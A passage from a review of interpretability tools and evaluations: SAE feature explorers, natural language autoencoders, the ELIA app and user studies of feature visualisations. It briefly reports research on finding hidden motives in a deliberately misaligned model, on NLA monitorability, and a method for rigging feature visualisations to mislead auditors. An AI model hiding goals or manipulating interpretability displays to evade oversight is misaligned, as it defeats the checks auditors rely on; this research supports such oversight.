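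These ratings are little evidence of whether the system makes researchers faster or more accurate. The published results do not include how many participants found a suitable feature or how long they took, and nobody tried the same task with another tool. Only three of the 12 participants had experience in explainability research. One participant thought the system could be useful to language model enthusiasts, which gives little support for building it around specialists.

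### Mapping related features

ConceptViz places features on its map by their labels, so a feature with a wrong label appears in the wrong part of the map. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions of the features instead. Its tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, leaves out most features. The user loads a list of concepts, and the tool keeps only features whose labels match one of them with a similarity above 0.5, a threshold the user can change. One list contains 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another contains 1,683 topics from eight academic disciplines. Yan and colleagues searched about 65,000 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B, about 1.7 million in total.

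The tool shows the selected features on a conventional flat map, which can even separate close neighbours, and beside it as a graph. It builds the graph with an algorithm called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius, *ε*.
2. Pick some features as centres and draw a ball of radius *ε* around each, until every feature lies in at least one ball.
3. Draw one node for each ball.
4. Connect two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

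If a node holds more than five features, the tool shrinks the radius by a tenth and tries again until no node exceeds that limit. The user can also change the limit.

Links in the graph are useful to a researcher because they have an exact meaning. Two connected nodes share at least one feature, which lies within the radius of both centres. Closeness on a flat map offers no such guarantee. But the graph depends on the radius. A large radius merges everything into a few nodes and a small one breaks the graph into fragments, so a researcher should check that a pattern persists when the radius changes.

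Yan and colleagues found one node with features for sugar, honey and bee, which connects the region for food with the region for animals. In another node, two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the flat map distorted how close they were. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and formed clearer groups in deeper ones. A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in layer after layer. This may be partly because the search matches words in labels, and not because of how the model organises its knowledge.

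All these examples come from the developers' own exploration. The developers report no user study, so we don't know whether other researchers would read the graph correctly or prefer it to a map. Starting from a list of concepts also has a drawback that matters particularly for this position. A list drawn up by people or by a language model contains only concepts that someone already has, so it keeps noise off the screen but also excludes the unfamiliar abstractions that Olah and colleagues hoped researchers would find.

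### Ranking features by the model's mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues use the model's behaviour to choose which features to examine. Their tool, SAEfarer, is for models that sort texts into classes, such as their example model, which assigns news articles to World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each token, the model produces an activation of 768 numbers, which the SAE represents using 8 of its 6,144 features.

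SAEfarer's rankings rest on the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model gives each label to items of each true class. The tool makes a separate matrix for every feature, from only those articles that activate it at least once. The user then picks a predicted label *p* and a true label *t*, and the tool computes

score = articles with the feature, predicted as *p* and truly *t* / all articles with the feature

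Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature fires on 200 articles. The model correctly labels 90 of them as Business and 70 as Sci/Tech. It misreads 30 Sci/Tech articles as Business and 10 Business articles as Sci/Tech. A researcher who wants to know why the model takes technology news for business news selects Business as the predicted label and Sci/Tech as the true one, and the feature scores 30/200, or 15 per cent. Two further settings, "Any" and "Different", make other questions possible:

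| Predicted label | True label | Question | Articles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Sci/Tech | How often does the model make this particular mistake? | 30 | 15% |
| Business | Any | How often does the model predict Business? | 120 | 60% |
| Any | Different | How often is the model wrong? | 40 | 20% |

Whether 15 per cent is a lot depends on how common the mistake is across all articles. If the model misreads 3 per cent of them in this way, the feature marks a group with five times the usual rate, but if the overall rate is 14 per cent, the feature is of no special interest. SAEfarer colours a feature's matrix to show how it differs from the matrix for the whole collection. Small numbers can also mislead. A feature that fires on only four articles, two of them misread, would score 50 per cent and rank at the top, so the tool shows how often each feature fires and lets users filter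 the list.

A feature can score highly without causing the mistake. For example, an article about a software company's profits may be hard to classify for other reasons, and a feature for software companies would then still score highly. To test whether the feature causes the mistake, the researcher would have to suppress it and run the model again, which SAEfarer does not offer. The ranking also gives weak and strong activations equal weight, although weak ones tend to be less meaningful.

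SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where many researchers already write their code, and has three tabs. "Overview" summarises the model's errors and how often features fire. "Feature Table" holds the ranking, with a small version of each chart on every row. "Feature Detail" is a dashboard with example texts, the confusion matrix, a box for testing new text and a chart of how the model's predictions change as the feature becomes more active.

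Five doctoral students who work on interpretability or explainability, all familiar with SAEs, tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and some practice questions, they explored the news model for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings clear and helpful, although not all of them found it obvious how to rank features by error rate. Their scores on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question rating of ease of use, ranged from 70 to 90 out of 100 and averaged 79, above the usual benchmark of 68.

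The students' requests are more informative than the score. A common request was to read the whole article instead of a few words around the strongest token. Some features had high error rates on articles where the model's answer looked reasonable, and without the full text the students could not tell whether the model or the official label was wrong. They also could not always reproduce a result by pasting a snippet into the test box, because words outside the snippet affect the activation. Kerrigan and colleagues may have misread a snippet themselves. They take a mention of the "uss enterprise" to mean the aircraft carrier, but the snippet reads "like something from the uss enterprise" and comes from a Sci/Tech article, so it may well refer to the spaceship in Star Trek.

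Most of the students also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and some wanted to find groups of features that fire together. Three asked to search for features by the tokens that activate them. These requests partly support the case for dense displays, because the students wanted more on the screen, but a newcomer could just as easily have asked for the full article and a search box.

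### Poor features

Some of the students doubted the features. One called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure", but thought it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs", which the student considered not very good. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not behave as expected in tests. Kerrigan and colleagues accept the criticism and suggest remedies that do not involve the interface: trying other sizes and levels of sparsity, using newer types of SAE, and ignoring padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length.

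An interface can help a researcher recognise a poor feature. In the superhero case, ConceptViz suggested three more features that were active on "Superman" and "Batman", and the expert soon saw that one of them, feature 12945, responded most strongly to texts with nothing in common. The expert could discard the feature but not improve it. If the SAE has no clean feature for the concept, better search and smoother zooming will only help the researcher find that out sooner. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a pattern on the screen may belong to one training run of the SAE and not to the model.

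Researchers using ConceptViz or SAE Semantic Explorer will also miss good features that have bad labels, because both tools find features through labels that a language model wrote. A search for "eight" would probably miss the "say 8" feature under its old label, "citation numbers". SAEfarer's ranking avoids this problem because it uses only activations and predictions, not feature labels. However, it requires someone to supply the correct class of every text, which is possible for news topics but not for most of what a chatbot does.

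### Libraries as interfaces

Researchers who write their own experiments use a programming library as their interface. These libraries give access to activations through hooks, which are points in the model where outside code can run. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's tools, researchers use hooks to store, modify, remove or replace activations. A good library should let them do this in the same way for every model, and without changing the model under study. Until recently, researchers had to choose between these two properties, as Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp*.

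TransformerLens, a popular library, rebuilds each type of model with uniform names for its parts. An experiment written for one model then works on the next, but somebody has to rewrite the model code by hand for every architecture, and the outputs may differ slightly from the original's. NNsight runs the original code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, so the model behaves exactly as published, but its parts keep the names the original programmers chose. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, and a researcher who compares the two has to keep track of both names.

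Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives the parts of different models the same names without changing the computation. It supports more than 50 model variants from families such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and the output of layer 5 is `layers_output[5]` in all of them. The original names still work, so researchers can go back to NNsight for anything unusual. The library also includes the logit lens and steering.

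Uniform names save typing, but more importantly, they protect against silent errors. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of as the first item in a tuple. Code that took the first item often still ran, but it now got the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. A researcher could have charted the wrong numbers without seeing any sign of a problem.

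To catch such errors, nnterp runs tests whenever it loads a model. It checks that the activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping a layer does not disturb the order of the model's computations. According to Dumas, the tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. He describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees, and subtle bugs may get past them. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because it relies on variable names in the original code, which may change with any release. It also requires a slower way of running the model and does not yet work on every architecture.

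Dumas concludes that the trade-off between exactness and convenience is not fundamental. This seems right for the operations that nnterp covers. But the paper reports which models pass the tests, not whether researchers make fewer mistakes or finish sooner when they use the library.

### What researchers say about their tools

Designers who put researchers first need to know what researchers find difficult, but there is little published evidence about this. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports 22 interviews with industry practitioners who built and used models, rather than with people who study the insides of networks. For these practitioners, interpretability work often meant that people in different roles compared their ideas of what a model does, partly to build trust within the organisation. If interpretability researchers work in a similar way, a tool that only its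 expert user can read will make it harder for her to convince colleagues.

More recently, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as these participants used SemanticLens, a study reported in *From Attribution to Action*. This web tool splits the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into SAE features and ranks them by their contribution to a prediction. Seven participants valued the example images that show what activates a feature, while four criticised the written descriptions as confusing. This fits what Olah and colleagues said about pictures and words, at least for a model that works with images.

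The interviews also suggest that expertise does not protect people from misunderstanding a control. SemanticLens has a slider *m* that runs from −1 to 1 and changes a feature's activation *a* to

*a′* = *a*(1 + *m*)

With the slider at −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged and at 1 it is twice as strong. Only one participant understood this. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and one thought the slider was fine-tuning the model (training it further). Either would change the model for every image, whereas the slider affects only the current run. Because the slider multiplies the activation *a*, a feature that is inactive on an image stays at zero wherever the slider is set. A researcher who tries to add a missing concept will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the concept does not matter. ConceptViz steers by adding a direction, so the same experiment there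 could have a large effect.

Rankings can influence experts too. Seven participants tried to correct the model by suppressing suspicious features, and only two by strengthening the right ones. Labarta and colleagues suspect that their table encouraged this, because it puts the features that contributed most to the wrong answer at the top. One participant asked for a score showing how a correction on one image affects the model on other images, so that users could decide whether to make it. That score might be more useful than extra detail about the image to someone who wants to change a model and not only inspect it.

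None of these studies compares a dense display with a simpler one, so the claim that simplification harms researchers remains plausible but untested. A study at Northeastern University may at least show what researchers complain about. Its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) invites people to 15- to 30-minute interviews about their experiences and "pain points" with mechanistic interpretability. Gwenyth Lincroft, who also worked on PatchLens, is one of the investigators. Researchers from other fields are also invited, so the study could show whether specialists and outsiders need different tools or mostly run into the same problems. The results do not seem to have appeared yet.

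## The case for explaining model internals in words

Interpretability tools that are opened to more people or tailored to researchers still present charts. Most people can read a sentence but not a circuit graph or a heatmap of token scores, so supporters of explanations in words want software to translate a model's internals into language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues for explanations in words partly by pointing to a limitation of the company's own earlier methods. The announcement says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret", whereas people can read text directly. Software can also search, summarise or translate text, and a screen reader can read it aloud.

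### Machine-written labels

The approach began with single neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2's largest version. Their method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
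2. Give a language model only the explanation, and have it predict the neuron's activations on a text.
3. Score the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations.

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored poorly, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Even a high score would not show that an explanation was correct, because an explanation can predict a neuron's activity by naming something that only tends to occur alongside the real cause.

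*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes stricter tests of the same labels, similar to the two conditions that Barez and colleagues set for the "blue" neuron. Even the labels assigned with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the labels implied.

### From an activation to a paragraph

A label describes one neuron or feature, but a single activation contains many features at once. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a way to describe the whole activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed version is a piece of English text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

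1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token in it. The software puts the activation *h* where the vector for that token would normally go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that *h* came from, and it produces a new vector, *ĥ*.
3. The software compares *ĥ* with *h*. The reconstructor learns to reduce the difference, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer favour explanations that lead to a smaller difference.

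The usual measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to that style. The verbalizer thus learns to imitate another model's guesses before training rewards it for text that helps rebuild the activation.

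One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to mention a mouse, a house and cheese in place of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, but the result is good evidence that the model was using something the explanation had identified.

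NLAs have also helped researchers investigate model behaviour. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Russian appeared in the NLA explanations long before the reply began. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3 per cent without one.

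The readers in these cases were researchers or AI agents, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a doctor or a policymaker would understand the text. The explanation for the couplet is in English, but a newcomer would need help with it. It opens with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and goes on to discuss the "final token".

### Useful explanations with false details

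The same explanation quotes a sentence, about wearing a white jacket, that is not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. For each of the four NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the claims.

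Yet the explanations were useful enough that a model given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. One example suggests how both results can hold. The source text says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly describes a passage about somebody's real name, but gives the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

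The 75 per cent figure may be somewhat harsh, because an accurate remark about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported by the text so far. Researchers also disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

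Readers can check the source text to catch an invented name in an explanation, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score does not test those claims either. Suppose an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If someone replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new wording led the reconstructor to produce a different vector.

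*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument with a test based on reconstruction error. An activation's own explanation scored better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than a fluent version of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The mouse experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what the model did, but it was a separate intervention and not part of the score.

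Many users want to know why a model gave an answer, but explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may not show this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Results on this test stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the NLA did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

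Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and confirming conclusions with another method. A trained researcher can confirm a conclusion by steering the model or building an attribution graph. A policymaker who needs explanations in words because she cannot read a graph cannot do this, which is a serious problem for the claim that words make trained interpreters unnecessary. Šekrst and Geld add that even researchers lack an independent check for hidden goals in a real model, where they most want the tool to work. They also worry that regulators who believe NLAs can read a model's mind will give the explanations the weight of a witness statement, and will clear a model if no suspicious explanation turns up.

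### Explanation as a conversation

A fixed paragraph cannot adapt to its reader. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model explain itself in conversation, as a teacher would. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative over several turns and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user gradually builds a more accurate picture of the model.

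Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chess example, which, like the others in their proposal, is hypothetical. AlphaZero's concepts have already helped grandmasters, and a conversational version of the program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It could then set puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. To test whether the lessons worked, a researcher would show the player new positions and ask whether the concept being taught applies.

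Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a weakness, which is that models cannot reliably explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules. A chatbot's account of itself may have no connection to the computation it describes, whereas an NLA's text at least depends on an activation. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while switching parts of it off, and compare its answers with what changed. They still think inspecting the internals is better suited to high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive, because a conversation may miss important behaviour.

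Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that two users who ask different follow-up questions receive different explanations, which makes results difficult to reproduce. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end that people can share and criticise. Everyone would then have the same document, but somebody would still have to check whether it was true.

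### ELIA

ELIA, a web application from February 2026, keeps the charts and adds a written explanation to each one. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built it for developers, policymakers and experts in other fields, and describe it in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. Each of its three pages offers a different analysis of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters.

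**Attribution** estimates how much each input token influenced each output token and shows the results as a heatmap. Users can choose among three methods, including occlusion, which removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The page also searches the model's training data for documents similar to the prompt.

Function vectors show what kind of task the prompt resembles. For each of 120 categories, such as naming a capital or detecting spam, ELIA averages the model's last-layer activations over five example prompts. It then measures how closely the activations for the user's prompt match the direction of each average, and plots the results in three dimensions.

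Circuit tracing draws an attribution graph using a small network, with 512 features per layer, that Eidt and Feldhus trained for OLMo-2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts both images and text, generates a name for each feature from a list of the tokens that activate it most. Such lists can be misleading.

Qwen also writes the explanations, using a picture of the chart and a summary of the most important values. Ordinary code produces the summary by fixed rules. Including it is a sensible precaution, since the model does not have to read every number off the picture.

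### Checking the narrative

Qwen's explanation of a chart can be fluent but wrong, so ELIA checks it. Qwen first splits the text into claims. Code compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart. For more abstract claims, such as one about the role of the early layers, Qwen judges whether the data make the claim plausible. The user sees a verdict and the evidence for each claim.

| Analysis | Claims verified | Share | Range across types of explanation |
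|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 181 of 204 | 88.7% | 86.8–91.8% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 96.8% | 91.7–100% |
| Circuit tracing | 297 of 308 | 96.4% | 96.0–97.8% |

Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit results as "uniformly perfect", which their own figures contradict, though the rates are high.

One objection is that the same model, Qwen, writes the text, extracts the claims and judges some of them. Eidt and Feldhus reply that the checker relies heavily on code, and that fixed rules and lists of accepted synonyms constrain Qwen when it acts as judge. They also run the judge at temperature zero with a fixed seed so that it gives the same verdict each time, but that verdict could still be wrong. The reported rates do not separate the claims that code checked from those that Qwen judged.

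In one of ELIA's published examples, a claim about the heatmap gives the score linking a full stop to the word "It" as 0.32, and infers that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". The checker verified the claim because both tokens had scores above 0.16. It tested the number but not the inference, which is the part a newcomer is most likely to remember.

Another claim is that high activations in the last layers are a sign that the model is confident in its answer. Qwen accepted this claim because late layers generally combine information to produce the output. The conclusion does not follow from this, and the same reasoning would justify accepting the claim for almost any prompt. The model's output probabilities would have been a more direct test.

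Even some of the matches against data are partly circular. When the narrative mentions a feature for "country-related terms", the checker looks for a feature with that name, but Qwen wrote both the narrative and the feature's name. A match shows only that the narrative agrees with the label, which may be wrong.

A separate experiment provides better evidence for the graphs. Eidt and Feldhus switched off the features and paths that ELIA had identified, and the output probabilities changed much more than when they switched off random ones. This suggests that the graphs include parts of the model that affect its output, but the experiment did not test the sentences about what those parts do.

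### Eighteen students

Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student used and rated all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. On average, novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Experience and score were not significantly correlated (Spearman's ρ = 0.30, *p* = 0.23), so Eidt and Feldhus suggest that ELIA "reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels".

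The result does not support that conclusion. A *p*-value of 0.23 means that chance alone would fairly often produce a correlation this strong, so the study cannot establish whether experience matters. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. A study would need about 85 participants to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

The scores were also too high to distinguish people who understood the analyses well from those who barely followed them. Novices got fewer than one of the nine questions wrong on average. The small differences in scores were in the order one would expect if experience helped.

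Most importantly, no group used ELIA without the written explanations, so the students might have done just as well with the charts alone, or the questions might have been easy. Many students also relied on the facilitator for context, and a person who can answer questions helps considerably more than a web page. Computer science students are also not typical of the policymakers and other outsiders ELIA is meant to reach.

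The heatmap received the lowest median score for ease of use, 3 out of 5, even though it came with a written explanation like the other charts, so the explanation evidently did not make up for a confusing display. Students found the main circuit graph overwhelming, but they praised the three-dimensional plot and a view that shows only the part of the circuit around one chosen feature. The study therefore offers better support for interactive charts that show less at once than for replacing charts with text.

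### Simpler text and faithful text

Leaving out details can make an explanation easier to read but less accurate, as with the label "floppy ear" for GoogLeNet's detectors. NLAs allow a rough measurement of how much accuracy is lost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. Quality became much worse when they shortened the explanation to two or three sentences or rewrote it to remove contradictions, so the original explanation's score does not apply to a tidy summary of it.

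Rewarding accuracy can also make explanations less informative. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewards true claims about the source text and penalises false ones. Using it for a short final phase of training made the explanations considerably more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are harder to prove false. ELIA's checker has a similar weakness, since it approves statements that early layers "lay the groundwork" for later ones. A high share of verified claims may therefore mean either that the text is accurate or that it says very little.

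Lek and colleagues changed the training so that the reconstructor has to recover an activation using a noisy copy and the explanation. On three models, the new explanations kept much of their usefulness. They had fewer writing defects than explanations from ordinary training, and unsupported claims increased less.

A designer can also put a simple sentence first and let readers open the detail behind it. Students who tried ELIA asked for something similar, with summaries, tooltips and a level of complexity that adapts to the user. ELIA already shows the evidence for each verdict, but a student who finds the heatmap confusing will struggle to judge whether a score of 0.32 justifies a sentence about what the model recognised.

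## The case for testing displays before trusting them

A clear display can mislead readers without giving them a reason to check it, whereas a student who finds a heatmap confusing at least knows that she hasn't understood it. Trained practitioners over-trust displays too. People who take the fourth position therefore want evidence that a display informs its readers before anyone distributes it.

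Evidence that a display helps people understand a model usually comes from a prediction test. One group studies the display and predicts how the model will respond to new inputs, while a comparison group does the same with a simpler display or none. Most of the large experiments on displays of a model's internals date from 2020 to 2023 and concern image networks that are now old. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models, though in much smaller studies.

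### Choosing between two photographs

Early tests of this kind dealt with explanations of a model's final decisions. Feature visualisations, the synthetic images that Olah and colleagues used for the channels of GoogLeNet, are meant to show what activates a unit inside the network. In theory they have an advantage over photographs. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and perhaps a lawn, while a synthetic image should contain only what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these images help people predict a unit's activation:

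1. The participant sees reference images for one unit, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They are synthetic in one condition and ordinary photographs in another. In a third condition there are none.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle of the screen. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that activates the unit more and reports how confident they are.
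4. The software shows the right answer.

Without reference images, the ten participants did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

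A second experiment, with 23 people, compared those who knew image networks with those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly, though they were too small to rule out a moderate difference. For this narrow task, the result supports opening such displays to non-specialists. Photographs again led to more correct answers, 91 per cent against 72.

Photographs may seem to have had an unfair advantage over synthetic images, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how a network treats ordinary images. That seems sound for most users, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are more useful for understanding how a network treats unusual inputs.

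### Harder questions

A person can choose the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the unit. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who believes it responds to whole dogs will still do well. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could tell what in a photograph activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of the picture. The patch lay where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

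Crowdworkers who had seen synthetic images were right about 67 per cent of the time. Those who had seen photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot scored 66 to 67 per cent. A group that saw no reference images still scored 60 per cent, presumably because covering the main object in a picture often matters most. The synthetic images seem to add 17 points over guessing, but they add only seven over seeing no display and nothing over photographs.

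In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no network easier to read than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, even though larger networks have room to give each concept its own unit. The newest designs did slightly worse. The study repeated the original task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. People scored around 80 per cent when the reference images were photographs.

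Even 80 per cent overstates how useful the display is, because the test images were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Participants had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, which told them much less about the rest of its behaviour.

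The usual way of making synthetic images also fails on many modern image networks, producing noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a fix that treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. The method holds the strengths at the average for natural photographs and optimises only the positions, which matter more for human recognition. The results look far better. One of the paper's scores measures how closely a synthetic image resembles real images of its class, but an image could score well and still not help anyone predict what the unit does.

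### Pictures that can show anything

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the feature visualisations showed something unrelated to the networks' normal behaviour. One method uses the fact that a classifier can easily tell a synthetic image from a photograph. Let *F* be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. Let *E* be the output of the classifier, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and let *k* be a very large number. The altered network then computes

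*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

For a photograph, *B* is zero and the new unit *A* behaves exactly like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, *C* is zero and *A* behaves like the doughnut unit. A feature visualisation of *A* therefore shows a doughnut, although no photograph of a doughnut activates *A*. The researchers could also make units display the Mona Lisa this way. Altering every feature visualisation in GoogLeNet's last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

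Another method needs no classifier and relies on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added a component that stays at zero for photographs and dominates at higher activations. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues think this will rarely be plausible, so they also looked for a similar problem in a network that nobody had altered. They measured how similarly each layer of GoogLeNet responds to two images, and calculated

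score = (*S*_picture − *S*_different) / (*S*_same − *S*_different)

Here *S*_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and *S*_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. *S*_picture is the similarity between photographs of a class and the synthetic image for that class. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the synthetic image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza was. It rose only in the last third.

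They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which seems too strong. The check covers only the last layer's units in one network, and the participants of Borowski and colleagues could hardly have reached 82 per cent if the pictures were unrelated to how the network processes photographs.

The theory in *Don't trust your eyes* asks when such a picture can be relied on, whatever the method of making it. A perfect feature visualisation gives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and the two values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation depends only on how visible an ear (*x*) and a snout (*y*) are, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

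unit P = 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*

unit Q = 0.1*x* + 0.9*y*

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the ear and snout are fully visible and their minimum of 0 when neither is, so their visualisations are identical. But a picture with an ear and no snout produces 0.9 in one unit and 0.1 in the other, and nobody can tell from the visualisations which unit is which.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Someone who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes is never wrong by more than

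(*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2

For neural networks, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error in predicting a unit's activation, or even a correct answer to whether an input's activation is nearer the unit's maximum or minimum. Full guarantees exist only for trivially simple units, such as one whose activation is constant or a linear function of a single number. If the activation is known to change slowly enough with the input, the pictures can establish whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum, but nothing more exact.

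A proof about guarantees concerns the worst case, so experiments with people are needed to find out how far real units are from it. The ear and the snout are still a useful warning for language models. Feature dashboards for these models rarely use synthetic inputs, but they often begin with the real examples that activate a feature most strongly, which also come from one end of its activation range.

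### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how real examples can mislead. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded one activation of 768 numbers per sentence. They then listed the ten sentences that activated a given neuron most.

On sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, neuron 221 in the last layer activated most strongly for questions about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, it activated most strongly for sentences that began with a date and reported a historical event. On a collection of novels, it activated most strongly for sentences in which someone took an object out of a pocket or bag. Each list of sentences alone suggests a clear concept, but the three concepts are unrelated.

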